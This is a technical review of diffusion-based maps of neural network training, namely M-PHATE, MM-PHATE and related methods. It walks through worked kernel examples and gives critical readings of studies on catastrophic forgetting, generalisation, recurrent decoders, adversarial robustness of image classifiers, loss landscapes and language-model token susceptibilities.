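Mishne draws the same pattern as the sum of two tables. The first contains the intraslice affinities, in one block per epoch along the main diagonal. The second contains the interslice affinities, which form short diagonals in the remaining blocks.

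A's link to itself strengthens from 0.169 between the first two epochs to 0.641 between the last two, because A slows down. The affinity between A and B stays at exp(−1), or 0.368, even as the gap between them grows from 1 to 8, because with only two units the bandwidth always equals the gap.

Larger networks have a similar limitation. If every distance within an epoch doubles, the intraslice affinities stay the same because the bandwidths double too. These affinities show which units are relatively alike, but not how widely the units have spread out. The overall spread can affect the kernel only through the interslice links.

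This small table is symmetric, but a larger one usually isn't. A unit in a crowded region has a narrow bandwidth, so its row may contain almost no affinity for an isolated unit, while the isolated unit's row has an affinity of 0.37 for it. M-PHATE averages the two values, giving about 0.18 in both places:

K′ = ½(K + Kᵀ)

where Kᵀ is the table with its rows and columns exchanged. Dividing each row of K′ by its sum then gives the diffusion operator, P.

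A random walk from A1 to B2 needs at least two steps, because the direct entry is zero. It can go through A2, changing epoch first, or through B1, changing unit first. After the rows are scaled, the route through A2 has a probability of 0.109 × 0.169 ≈ 0.018, and the route through B1 has a probability of 0.237 × 0.013 ≈ 0.003. The route through A2 is more likely because A changed less than B between the two epochs.

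A two-step walk between different units at different epochs can pass only through the first unit at the second epoch or the second unit at the first epoch, however many units and epochs the kernel contains. Longer walks have many more routes, and PHATE combines them when it takes the t-th power of P.

PHATE then compares the rows of this matrix and draws the points in two or three dimensions. Gigante and colleagues give PHATE's usual formula, which uses logarithms, but list the setting γ = 0 for their own maps. According to the documentation of Scanpy, a software library for single-cell data, γ = 1 gives logarithms and γ = 0 gives square roots.

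Square roots are a compromise between PHATE's logarithms and the plain probabilities of diffusion distance. With square roots, doubling a probability of 0.1 adds ten times as much to the sum of squares as doubling one of 0.01. Distant points therefore have less influence on the published M-PHATE maps than they would with PHATE's default setting. Unlike logarithms, square roots are also defined for probabilities of exactly zero.

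### The first map of a network in training

In the first example, the digit-reading network, 192 units at 300 epochs give 57,600 points, so the kernel has 57,600², or about 3.3 billion, entries. A point's affinity can be nonzero only with the 192 units at its own epoch, including itself, and with the same unit at the other 299 epochs. Each row therefore has at most 491 nonzero entries, and the whole kernel has at most about 28 million, less than 1% of the total.

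At eight bytes per number, the full kernel would take up about 27 gigabytes, while storing only the entries that can be non-zero takes 0.23 gigabytes, plus some space to record their positions. But a walk of two steps can in principle connect any point to any other, so P² may have no zeros, which would eliminate the saving. Gigante and colleagues therefore used PHATE's shortcut and ran the walk between 3,000 landmarks. They ran their experiments on a workstation with a terabyte of memory.

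The trained network correctly classified 96% of the images held back for validation. Gigante and colleagues coloured its map in three ways: by epoch, by layer and by the digit that most strongly activated each unit.

The colours for epochs run in order along the map, with large jumps between early epochs and progressively smaller steps as training settles. The method partly builds in this order, so the shrinking steps are better evidence about training than the order is. The fixed bandwidth doesn't adjust to how fast a unit changes, and nothing in the kernel would make early epochs lie further apart than late ones.

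In the later epochs, units that respond most strongly to the same digit begin to cluster. This is partly a check that the map works, because the colours and positions come from the same activations. Units with almost identical responses should be close together and usually share a colour. More interestingly, the clusters emerge during training, which fits the idea that the units are learning to tell the digits apart.

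Units from different layers also often lie close together. The kernel contains no information about layers, so the method does not force this mixing. The mixing suggests that units at different depths respond to the images in similar ways. Comparing their weights directly could not have shown this, because a first-layer unit has 784 weights, one for each pixel, and a later unit has 64. All these observations come from inspecting a map of a single training run, and another run might have grouped its units differently.

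### Adding the steps of a sequence

A recurrent network uses the same units and weights at every step of a sequence. A unit's activation depends on the current input and on the network's state after the previous step, so it may respond very differently at the beginning and end of a sequence. M-PHATE has no separate index for sequence steps.

The method in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, MM-PHATE for short, adds one. Its table lists activations for n epochs, s time steps, m units and p input sequences. After z-scoring each unit at each time step of each epoch, it uses two kinds of affinity:

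K((τ, ω, i), (τ, ω, j)) = exp(−‖T(τ, ω, i) − T(τ, ω, j)‖^α / σ(τ, ω, i)^α)

K((τ, ω, i), (η, ν, i)) = exp(−‖T(τ, ω, i) − T(η, ν, i)‖² / ε²)

The first links different units at the same epoch τ and time step ω. The second links a unit to itself at any other combination of epoch η and time step ν. Every other entry is zero, and the symmetrisation and PHATE steps are unchanged.

The researchers treat each combination of epoch and time step as one slice and run M-PHATE on all n × s slices. A unit at step 3 of epoch 10 can therefore have a direct link to itself at step 90 of epoch 150. The strength of the link depends only on the activations, so the kernel does not distinguish one more step through a sequence from one more epoch of training. To tell the two apart, the researchers colour the map once by epoch and once by time step. They also warn that abrupt changes, such as restarting training,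 may make the maps harder to interpret, because the method relies on continuity.

The extra index makes the kernel much larger. One of the paper's networks predicts the direction of a monkey's arm movement from brain recordings. It has 20 long short-term memory units, which can retain information over many steps. With 600 time steps and 200 epochs, these units give 2.4 million points, so a full kernel would have 5.8 trillion entries.

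Leaving out the zeros helps less than it did for the digit network. Each point can link to all 120,000 copies of its unit, which are a twentieth of all the points, so about 288 billion entries can be non-zero. At eight bytes each, they would take 2.3 terabytes. The number of links between copies of a unit grows with the square of the number of slices, so doubling either the time steps or the epochs roughly quadruples the memory.

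The researchers therefore kept only 100 evenly spaced time steps, and only the first 29 epochs plus every fifth epoch after that. This leaves about 128,000 points and 0.8 billion possible non-zero entries, which take up around 7 gigabytes. They could make the map on a laptop with 40 gigabytes of memory. Sampling the early epochs more densely shows the start of training in more detail, but any change that appears and disappears between two sampled moments is lost. Keeping only the last time step would cut the data to 4,000 points even with all 200 epochs, but the map could no longer show how a unit's activity changes as the network processes a sequence.

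## What have these maps shown about forgetting, generalisation and recurrent networks?

Gigante and colleagues used M-PHATE to study why networks forget old tasks, and why some memorise their training data instead of generalising to new data. In both cases they reduced each map to a single number and compared it with the network's performance. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* also checks some of its findings about recurrent networks with measurements that don't use a map.

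### Forgetting over five tasks

Neural networks tend to lose earlier skills quickly when they learn something new. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because it was much worse than in humans.

To reproduce it, Gigante and colleagues divided the ten handwritten digits into five pairs. A network with two layers of 400 hidden units learned to tell one pair apart for four epochs, then moved on to the next. They tried three settings:

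- **Task learning:** each pair has its own two outputs, and the program tells the network which pair it is dealing with.
- **Domain learning:** all five pairs share the same two outputs.
- **Class learning:** there are ten outputs, one per digit, and no hint about the pair. While the network trains on one pair, it does best by never predicting the other eight digits, which strongly encourages forgetting.

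They also compared training with Adagrad, Adam and rehearsal. Adagrad and Adam are standard rules for adjusting the weights. Rehearsal uses Adam but fills half of each batch with stored examples from earlier tasks.

On the maps, the hidden units of the best networks mostly stayed in the same arrangement when the task changed. In the worst networks, which were trained with Adam, the arrangement changed suddenly at the switch, an effect called "collapse". The second layer changed mostly in the first two or three of the 16 slices recorded for each task, while the first layer kept changing throughout and collapsed more.

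To measure this stability, Gigante and colleagues clustered the units by map position, once before and once after each switch. They compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often both groupings agree about whether a pair of units belongs together. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They averaged it over the four switches, six choices for the number of clusters, and 20 random seeds.

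| Setting | Training scheme | Final validation loss | Cluster agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rehearsal | 0.047 | 0.741 |
| Task | Adagrad | 0.104 | 0.772 |
| Task | Adam | 0.042 | 0.716 |
| Domain | Rehearsal | 0.709 | 0.719 |
| Domain | Adagrad | 0.462 | 0.768 |
| Domain | Adam | 1.062 | 0.740 |
| Class | Rehearsal | 2.904 | 0.614 |
| Class | Adagrad | 1.884 | 0.632 |
| Class | Adam | 4.156 | 0.466 |

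The paper describes a strong negative correlation between agreement and loss but prints it as 0.94, without a minus sign. Recomputing it from the nine conditions gives a Pearson correlation of −0.95, so the omission is probably a typo. Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and a few extreme points can dominate it. Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, is much weaker, at −0.68.

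The result depends on the three class-learning conditions, which have the three highest losses and the three lowest agreements. Without them, the Pearson correlation is −0.12 and the Spearman correlation is +0.09, so almost no relationship remains. In task learning, the order is the reverse of what the theory predicts. Adagrad has the most stable clusters but the highest loss, and Adam has the least stable clusters but the lowest loss.

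Comparing losses across the settings is also questionable. With the usual cross-entropy loss, guessing evenly gives a loss of 0.69 with two outputs and 2.30 with ten, so class learning starts from a higher loss whatever happens to the hidden units. The table is good evidence that class learning disrupts the units more than the other settings do, but it gives little reason to think that stable clusters predict less forgetting within a setting.

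In *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, Zhu and Jin (2026) measured collapse without a map, using effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the activations fill. Effective rank is the exponential of the same kind of entropy that PHATE uses to choose t, calculated from the singular values of the activation table. For an ordinary network learning the same kind of digit pairs in the task setting, it fell from about 45 at the second task to about 12 at the fourth. Forgetting, measured as the drop from peak accuracy, rose to about 40% by the fifth task. When the network replayed old examples, its effective rank kept rising and it forgot almost nothing.

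This supports the general idea that forgetting accompanies a change in the hidden units. But low rank does not always mean forgetting, since a recurrent network in the same study had a low effective rank under every training scheme, including replay, which almost eliminated its forgetting. The two kinds of collapse also differ, because a network can regroup its units without losing any dimensions, so Zhu and Jin's result does not confirm the pattern on the M-PHATE maps.

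### Spread on the map and generalisation

For the second problem, Gigante and colleagues trained eight networks with three layers of 128 units for 300 epochs:

- one had no special treatment
- two had penalties on large weights
- two had penalties on large activations
- one used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training
- one learned digits with randomly shuffled labels
- one learned images made of random pixels.

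Memorisation is measured here as the gap between training loss and validation loss. A map's spread is the variance of its points within each slice, summed over the whole run. The dropout network had a spread of 382 and a gap of −0.09, while the random-pixel network had a spread of 0.03 and a gap of 0.92. Over all eight networks, the Spearman correlation between spread and gap was −0.98. It was −0.95 when the maps were built from training images, so the method does not need separate validation data.

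Their explanation is that a network can memorise random labels only by picking up on tiny differences between images. Most units then don't respond to most images, so the units look alike. They suggest that penalising activations has a similar effect. Dropout makes units less alike, because units switched off at different times receive different training signals. The network then depends less on small differences between training images.

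If there are no ties, a correlation of −0.98 among eight networks means the two rankings are exact opposites except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Only 8 of the 40,320 possible orderings are at least this close to a perfect reversal, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, the eight networks are not a random sample, and their different treatments could affect the spread and the gap separately. Their spreads also look more like two groups than a smooth scale, which a rank correlation does not show. In the maps built from training images, the untreated network, the dropout network and the two with weight penalties have spreads between 28 and 77. The random-label and random-pixel networks, and one with an activation penalty, are all below 0.7. PHATE also set the number of random-walk steps separately for each map, and longer walks pull points together, so some of the difference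 in spread may come from that setting.

The random-label network's losses cast more serious doubt on the explanation. If the network had memorised its labels, its training loss would be close to zero. Its validation loss would be at least about 2.3, the loss from guessing, because random labels teach it nothing about the true digits. The gap between the two should therefore be at least about 2.3, but the paper reports 0.15. Assuming this is ordinary cross-entropy loss, the network had memorised very little after 300 epochs, which may be why its units looked alike.

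The experiment suggests that spread might predict generalisation. Testing this would require comparing many networks given the same treatment, to see whether those with more spread also have smaller gaps. Directly measuring the correlations between units' activations would show whether the units become more alike.

### Test systems with known answers

Nobody knows in advance what the map of a real network should look like, so *Multiway Multislice PHATE* starts with artificial data from two simple systems whose behaviour changes at a known point, called a bifurcation.

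The first, the Hopf system, describes a point circling in a plane. Its distance r from the centre changes at the rate μr − r³, where μ is a control parameter. The point spirals into the centre if μ is negative and settles onto a circle of radius √μ if μ is positive. In the pitchfork system, one coordinate x changes at the rate μx − x³ and there is no rotation, so for positive μ the point settles at √μ or −√μ.

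The researchers treated each value of μ as a training epoch and created hidden units by adding noise to a signal calculated from the point's position. In the main Hopf test, μ rose from −1 to 2 for six units and stayed at −1 for four others. MM-PHATE showed the six changing units moving onto a loop after μ passed zero, with the epochs in order. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP mostly showed the signal getting larger.

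The loops from later epochs lay on top of each other on the MM-PHATE map, even though the true circle grows to a radius of 1.41. This is useful for studying the type of motion rather than its size. The overlap may be largely due to z-scoring, which removes differences in size before MM-PHATE builds its kernel. The researchers centred the data for the other three methods but did not describe rescaling it, so the test does not show how much of the advantage comes from the random walk.

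MM-PHATE also separated Hopf units from pitchfork units, even after the researchers smoothly distorted the coordinates of both systems. As a control, they made two copies of the same Hopf motion and distorted only one. MM-PHATE separated the copies, whereas a method that ignored such distortions would have put them together. Both copies still formed recognisable loops. A gap between two groups of units on a map therefore doesn't show that they follow different dynamics.

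The researchers also used the Hopf system to test two measures of spread. Intra-step entropy measures how widely the units are scattered on the map at one epoch and one time step. Inter-step entropy measures how widely a single unit's positions are scattered over the time steps of one epoch. Both describe distances on the map, not the amount of information in the network.

Intra-step entropy passed the test, rising for the changing units near the bifurcation as it did in the original system. The researchers report that the true inter-step entropy rises as μ passes zero while the value on the MM-PHATE map falls, yet they count this as a match. Unless one of these descriptions is wrong, the test does not validate inter-step entropy.

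### A network that decodes reaching movements

The main real example is the 20-unit recurrent network that predicts the direction of a monkey's reach. The data consist of 193 reaches in eight directions, 115 for training and 78 for testing. In the analysed run, the network reached 74% validation accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Intra-step entropy on its map was fairly steady until about epoch 30. Between epochs 30 and 50, as accuracy began to improve, it fell for the early part of each reach and rose for the later part. It then rose for most time steps until about epoch 90, when validation accuracy levelled off and the network began to overfit. After that, entropy kept rising for the early time steps but fell for the later ones.

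The researchers interpreted this as a shift of useful information towards the later time steps. They checked it in three ways:

- **Linear probes:** they trained simple classifiers to predict the reach direction from the hidden units at each time step. Before epoch 30 the results hardly changed. The later time steps then improved steadily, while the early ones peaked around epochs 50 to 60 and got worse on test data.
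- **Ablations:** they set part of the input to zero without retraining the network. With only the early input, accuracy rose and then declined. With only the later input, it improved more slowly. The full sequence always worked best.
- **Mutual information:** they estimated how much each unit's activity revealed about the reach direction, then averaged over the units. The average rose during training and was higher at later time steps.

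The probes give the strongest support because they find a similar change in timing without using the map. They also cover every time step, so their detailed results don't depend on the boundary between early and late. For the ablations and summary curves, the researchers put that boundary at step 350 because the entropy curves on the map diverged there, so these checks are less independent of the map. The detailed ablation results also come from training data, so they show which inputs the network relied on, but not which helped it with new reaches.

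All three checks support the claim that later time steps carry more information about the reach, but none directly tests why the units spread out or draw together on the map. The data set is also small. With 78 test reaches, one reach changes the accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between epochs mean little.

The map also suggested dividing the 20 units into groups of 12 and 8 by their inter-step entropy. Units in one group kept responding differently at different time steps, while those in the other gradually stopped doing so. A network built only from the first kind of unit was much more accurate than one built from the second, which showed that the grouping mattered for the task. Comparing the groups with random sets of 12 and 8 units would show how much of the difference comes from their sizes.

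The researchers also trained 100-unit networks on the reaching data with some of the labels shuffled. Intra-step entropy at the last epoch fell as they shuffled more labels, which agrees with the low spread of the random-label network in M-PHATE. But when they trained networks of 10 to 50 units on the correct labels, entropy generally rose as overfitting began. An overfitting network can therefore have either a high or a low spread, which limits the measure's use as a general warning sign.

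### Recognising activities from a phone

The second real example is a 30-unit recurrent network that recognises six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphone motion-sensor data. After 1,000 epochs of training on data from 21 people, it reached 84% accuracy on data from nine others.

Around epoch 7, the units' path across the map during a sequence changed direction. To measure this, the researchers averaged the units' positions at each time step and calculated how much of the resulting path ran along a fixed axis. This score, which can range from −1 to 1, changed from negative to positive just as accuracy rose sharply.

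Later in training, intra-step entropy for the last part of each sequence levelled off and then dropped while validation accuracy improved. In the reaching network, entropy at late time steps rose during the main improvement and fell only after validation accuracy stopped improving. The researchers suggest that the phone data are easier to compress, since 6 principal components capture 95% of their variance, compared with 35 for the reaching data. Whatever the reason, a fall in entropy alone does not show whether a network is improving.

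For this network, they compared the map only with accuracy and loss. The change of direction at epoch 7 coincides with a real improvement but is known only from the map. Probes like those used on the reaching network could show whether the information in the hidden units changed at the same time.

### Images in place of hidden units

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, used M-PHATE to map test images instead of hidden units. They studied adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Three of their 48 digit-reading networks were ordinary, and the other 45 were trained to resist attacks, using three kinds of attack at five strengths.

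For each network, Ismalej and colleagues put 1,000 clean images and their attacked versions on one map. One of the three attacks, the L∞ attack, scales its changes so that the largest one matches a set limit. When each group of networks was tested on the attack it had trained against, the group trained against the L∞ attack lost the least accuracy. But averaged over all three attacks at the three highest strengths, that group's images moved further on the map than those of the other defended networks. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that ranking defences by accuracy and ranking them by the stability of a network's internal representations can give opposite results. One reason for the group's good accuracy is that the L∞ attack is weak. At medium strength it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points, while an attack that changed every pixel by the full limit lowered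 it by 23.2 points.

They repeated their measurements on the raw activations, which shows how much the map affected the results. One test measured how often an attacked image still had its clean original among its ten nearest clean images. For the ordinary networks under the full-limit attack at the second-highest strength, this was true of 87% of images in the raw activations but only 25% on the map. Most images had stayed near their originals, but the map made them look displaced.

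Measuring on the map instead of in the raw activations can even reverse a ranking. Ismalej and colleagues also measured the overall difference between the clean and attacked images with a statistic that is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. Under the strongest L2 attack, which limits the total size of the change, the networks trained against the L∞ attack scored 0.014 on the map, while the other two defended groups each scored about 0.008. In the raw activations, the same networks scored lowest, at 0.0065 compared with 0.0072 and 0.0089. The conclusion that they were the least stable therefore depends partly on using the map.

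## What changes when each point is a whole network or a token?

PHATE needs only a table of distances, so a point on its map can be anything researchers know how to compare. Besides hidden units, researchers have mapped whole networks, comparing them by their weights or by how each network arranges a fixed set of inputs. Others have used a similar method to map the tokens a language model reads.

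### Jumping away from a trained network

Horoi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, made each point a network's full list of weights. They were studying the loss landscape, which assigns a loss to every possible setting of the weights, and wanted to know whether networks that generalise well end up in differently shaped regions of it. The whole landscape has far too many dimensions to explore, so they sampled the surroundings of each trained network with a procedure they call "jump and retrain":

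1. Choose a random direction in weight space and rescale it so that the part belonging to each filter (a group of weights that detects one feature) is as long as the filter itself.
2. Move the trained network along this direction by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times that length.
3. Retrain it from there for 40 or 50 epochs with the original optimiser.
4. Save the weights and the loss after every epoch.

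Four random directions, four jump sizes and 40 epochs give 640 points for each network.

They made the map by running PHATE with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights and ignores their overall size. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the original weights. A jump of size 1 therefore turns the list of weights by about 45 degrees, a cosine distance of 0.29, while a jump of 0.25 turns it by only 14 degrees.

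The 108 networks were image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They differed in depth, width, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and use of data augmentation (randomly flipping and cropping the training images). All reached a training loss near zero, but test accuracy ranged from about 85% without weight decay and augmentation to about 95% with them.

On the map of a network that generalised well, the retraining paths form a star, because each path heads back to the centre without first moving outward. For a network that generalised badly, the paths start near the middle, drift towards the edges and only sometimes return. For a network that had memorised random labels, the paths also drift outward after small jumps, but after large jumps they come back, with some sideways movement.

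Horoi and colleagues conclude that a good solution attracts nearby networks, but weight decay may explain part of the pattern more simply. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, while the loss restores only the weights that matter for the predictions, so a random displacement gradually fades. If retraining kept each network's original weight decay, networks trained with it would have had an extra pull back towards the centre.

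To check whether the sampled points contain information about generalisation, the team sorted the networks into five classes by test loss and trained 11 simple classifiers to predict the class from the training losses and accuracies at the 640 points. They repeated this with points sampled without retraining, and also tried to predict each network's weight decay and use of augmentation.

| Sampling method | Five generalisation classes | Three weight decay settings | Augmentation or not |
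|---|---|---|---|
| Jump and retrain | 39.2% | 58.2% | 72.1% |
| Random directions, no retraining | 31.8% | 55.7% | 67.6% |
| Three-dimensional grid, no retraining | 30.1% | 51.1% | 62.3% |
| Guessing | 20.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Jump and retrain does best, but its lead is modest given standard errors of around four percentage points in most comparisons. Retraining with a network's own settings could also reveal those settings directly, regardless of the landscape's shape. The classifiers never used positions on the map, so the test supports the sampling method rather than PHATE.

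### Measuring valleys and barriers

The team also described each region with persistent homology, which tracks how separate pieces and loops appear and disappear as a threshold rises. They linked every sampled point to its 20 nearest neighbours by PHATE's potential distance, so the flattening into two dimensions did not affect the result. They then raised a loss threshold from zero, adding each point when the threshold reached its loss.

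Suppose two valleys have lowest points with losses of 0.1 and 0.2, and the lowest route between them peaks at 0.6. The shallower valley appears at 0.2 and merges into the deeper one at 0.6, so it lasts for 0.4 as a separate piece and contributes 0.4², or 0.16, to the total persistence. A landscape with many separate valleys and high barriers has a large total.

Across the 108 networks, those with higher total persistence tended to have higher test loss. Total persistence was highest in networks trained without weight decay and relatively low in those with the strongest weight decay, 0.001. Horoi and colleagues show this in a plot but give no correlation coefficient. They also don't compare networks within a single weight decay setting, so weight decay could be lowering both persistence and test loss without one affecting the other.

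### Equal functions with distant weights

A basic weakness of maps of weights is that swapping a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function. Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units, one output and no biases. If the weights into the hidden units are 1 and 3, and the weights out of them are 2 and −1, the full list is (1, 3, 2, −1). Swapping the hidden units changes the list to (3, 1, −1, 2), but the network still computes the same function.

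Swapping the hidden units gives (3, 1, −1, 2). The output is the same sum in a different order, but the distance between the two lists is √(2² + 2² + 3² + 3²), or about 5.1. Their cosine distance is 0.87, close to the value of 1 for unrelated lists. Changing the last weight of the original list from −1 to 0 moves the list a distance of only 1, but it removes one unit's contribution to the output.

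The units in a layer of 64 can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways. Two networks that started from different random weights and learned the same solution would almost certainly have their units in different orders, so a map of weights would place them far apart.

Jump and retrain largely avoids this problem because every path on a map begins near the same trained network, so the units are unlikely to change places. However, each map covers only the surroundings of one network. One can compare the overall shapes of two maps, such as a star and an outward drift, but not the positions of their points.

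### Comparing networks by how they arrange the same images

In *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024) compared networks without using their weights. They gave every network the same 100 test images, recorded the activations of one hidden layer, and built a diffusion operator from the distances between the images' activations. The operator is a 100-by-100 matrix regardless of how many units the layer has, and reordering the units doesn't change it because the distances stay the same.

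For example, take two photographs of cats and one of a dog. One network places the cats together and the dog far away, while another gives all three photographs the same activations. Their diffusion operators are:

| Photograph | Network that separates the animals | Network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Cat 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Dog | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

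The distance between the networks is the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries, which here is exactly 1. Abel and colleagues calculated this distance for every pair of networks and gave the distances to PHATE, which ran a second random walk, this time from network to network.

They mapped three groups of 200 networks: simple fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and pretrained residual networks trained for two more epochs on CIFAR-10. Within each group, all networks started from the same weights, but each used a different combination of eight learning rates, five momentum values and five weight decay values. Each network appears once, after training, so the maps don't show the path it took during training.

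High-performing networks did cluster. For the digit readers, the team calculated the average distance on the map between the most accurate networks and divided it by the average distance between all 200. They repeated this with three other ways of comparing networks:

| What they compared | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion operators | 0.079 | 0.135 | 0.137 |
| Links to each image's five nearest neighbours | 0.179 | 0.226 | 0.331 |
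| Raw distances between images | 0.235 | 0.445 | 0.475 |
| Weights | 0.372 | 0.532 | 0.550 |

All four methods put the best networks closer together than average, and diffusion operators did so most strongly. The order of hidden units probably explains little of the poor result for weights, because every network started from the same weights.

The fixed bandwidth may exaggerate the clustering. At this bandwidth, two images at a distance of 2 have an affinity of only 0.0003. If a network places all images at least this far apart, a random walk almost never leaves its starting image, and the operator is close to the identity matrix. Any two such networks would look nearly identical, even if they grouped the images differently. The more accurate networks did spread their images more widely, both between and within classes. But clustering also appears in the raw distances, which don't use a bandwidth,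 so the bandwidth can't explain all of it.

Direct measurements of the hidden layer support the main finding. Accuracy rose with the distance between class centres, with an r² (the share of variance explained by a straight-line fit) of 0.89 for the digit readers and the residual networks, and 0.74 for the convolutional networks. Abel and colleagues also suggest using the map to choose training settings. They tested this by averaging common settings among the 30 most accurate digit readers and training a network, which reached 97.04% accuracy. Since they picked those 30 by accuracy rather than by position on the map, the test does not show that the map helped.

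### Summarising training with one number

A diffusion operator can also be summarized by a single number, without drawing a map. *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) computes this number from a layer's activations on a set of inputs. It corrects the affinities for uneven density, then applies the entropy formula that PHATE uses to choose t. The entropy is higher when more of the operator's eigenvalues are non-negligible.

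In the example with three photographs, the network that separates the animals has eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0. Each nonzero eigenvalue is half the total, so the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. The other network has eigenvalues of 1, 0 and 0, so its entropy is zero. In general, the entropy of k well-separated clusters approaches log k as t grows.

High entropy does not show that the clusters match the labels, so Liao and colleagues defined a second measure, diffusion spectral mutual information. It is the entropy of all the inputs minus the average entropy within each class. The network that separates cats from dogs scores 0.69 − 0 = 0.69, and the other scores zero. If a network instead formed two clusters, each with half of the cats and half of the dogs, its entropy would be 0.69 both overall and within each class, so its mutual information would be zero.

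*A Novel Entropy and Mutual Information Measure for High Dimensional Data* reports experiments with six kinds of image network, trained on three data sets using ordinary labels, self-supervision without labels, or random labels. Entropy rose during training in all three cases, so rising entropy alone is not a sign of good learning. Mutual information with the true labels rose when the networks learned something useful, but not when they fitted random labels.

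According to Liu, entropy rises steadily if it starts low, but falls and then rises if it starts high. Networks initialized to have low entropy learned faster and performed better. Across 962 pretrained image networks, mutual information with the labels correlated strongly with accuracy.

Abel and colleagues also found higher diffusion spectral entropy in more accurate networks, but their stated setting of t = 0 can't be right. Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so all 100 shares would be equal and every network would have the same entropy, log 100.

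Related entropy measures rise in some studies and fall in others. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) reports that spectral entropy increased in nearly all layers of a transformer over 100 epochs, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) links a fall in entropy to networks that generalise long after fitting their training data. The second paper calculates entropy from how variance is shared among directions in the last hidden layer, whereas Liao and colleagues use a random walk, so their results are not directly comparable.

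### One coordinate for 50,000 weights

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, reduced the weights at each epoch to one number. They treated training as a temporal network, a set of nodes whose links change over time. They calculated the distance between the weights at every pair of epochs and used classical MDS to place the epochs on a line. If these are straight-line distances, the result is the first PCA component of the weights.

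Their network had 64 hidden units and about 50,000 weights, and learned to read handwritten digits. They trained it on the full data set at every step, so batch selection added no randomness. For each of 50 random starts, they made five copies of the network, changed each weight by at most 10⁻⁸, and measured how quickly the copies moved away from the original during training. If the gap grows as exp(λt) after t epochs, λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value means training is chaotic.

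The single coordinate showed much the same pattern as the full set of weights. Training was smooth at low learning rates and became chaotic at higher ones. At a learning rate of about 7.5, training was chaotic from nearly every starting point, and the network also reached 90% accuracy in the fewest epochs. Learning failed at still higher rates.

Much of the agreement is to be expected, although Jiménez-González and colleagues call it remarkable. If a gap grows exponentially in one direction, its projection onto a line grows at the same rate unless the line is perpendicular to that direction. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the coordinate preserves other features of training.

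The team also tried a harder test, estimating when a copy stops behaving like the original. On the line, they took this to be the epoch when the exponential growth of the gap levels off. They compared it with the epoch when the two networks' test accuracies stopped rising and falling together, and found a correlation of 0.69, so one estimate accounts for about half of the variance in the other. The team attributes the mismatch to the accuracy curves, which can look alike even when the weights differ.

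They also trained 250 slightly altered copies from each of ten starts, ordered the final positions along the line, and measured the gaps between neighbours. After dividing each gap by the average for its start, they found no difference between the ten distributions in a statistical test. They suggest that this reflects a general pattern in how solutions are arranged in the loss landscape. But two solutions that are far apart in 50,000 dimensions can be neighbours on a line, so the gaps do not measure the distances between solutions.

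### Tokens as cells

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, extended the biological analogy by treating each token in its context as a cell. They studied a small transformer with two layers and three million weights. In place of gene activity, they recorded how the token depends on each of the model's 16 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

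They call each of these 16 numbers a susceptibility. To estimate one, they make many small random changes to the weights, favouring changes that keep the overall loss low. In simplified form, the susceptibility of a token to a head is

χ = −Cov(change in overall loss, token's loss − overall loss)

where the change in overall loss comes from altering only that head, and the covariance is positive when the two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose three equally likely changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0, 1 and 2, and the token's loss by 0, 3 and 6. The token's extra loss is 0, 2 and 4, the covariance is 1.33, and the susceptibility is −1.33. Damaging the head hurts this token more than most, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

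The same number also approximates, up to a constant factor, how fast the head's local learning coefficient changes as the token becomes slightly more common in that context in the data. This coefficient measures model complexity, and is lower where more directions in weight space leave the loss almost unchanged.

Wang and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including computer code, patents and emails. They mapped these susceptibilities at training steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 using UMAP, which is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close. The result is a long, thin shape that they call the "rainbow serpent", after the coloured bands formed by different types of token.

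The serpent is long because the first principal component holds 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. Tokens that most heads support lie at one end, and tokens that most heads suppress lie at the other. Since the heads largely agree, this axis reveals little about how they specialize. The bands across the body are more informative, and they go from barely visible at step 900 to clear by step 17,500.

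One band contains induction tokens, which complete a pair that appeared earlier in the text, such as "cat" in a second occurrence of "the cat". Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, these tokens separated from the rest and the serpent became thicker. Earlier studies of the same model found that the attention heads that copy such pairs develop around this time. The second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens also rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the thickening is not just an effect of UMAP.

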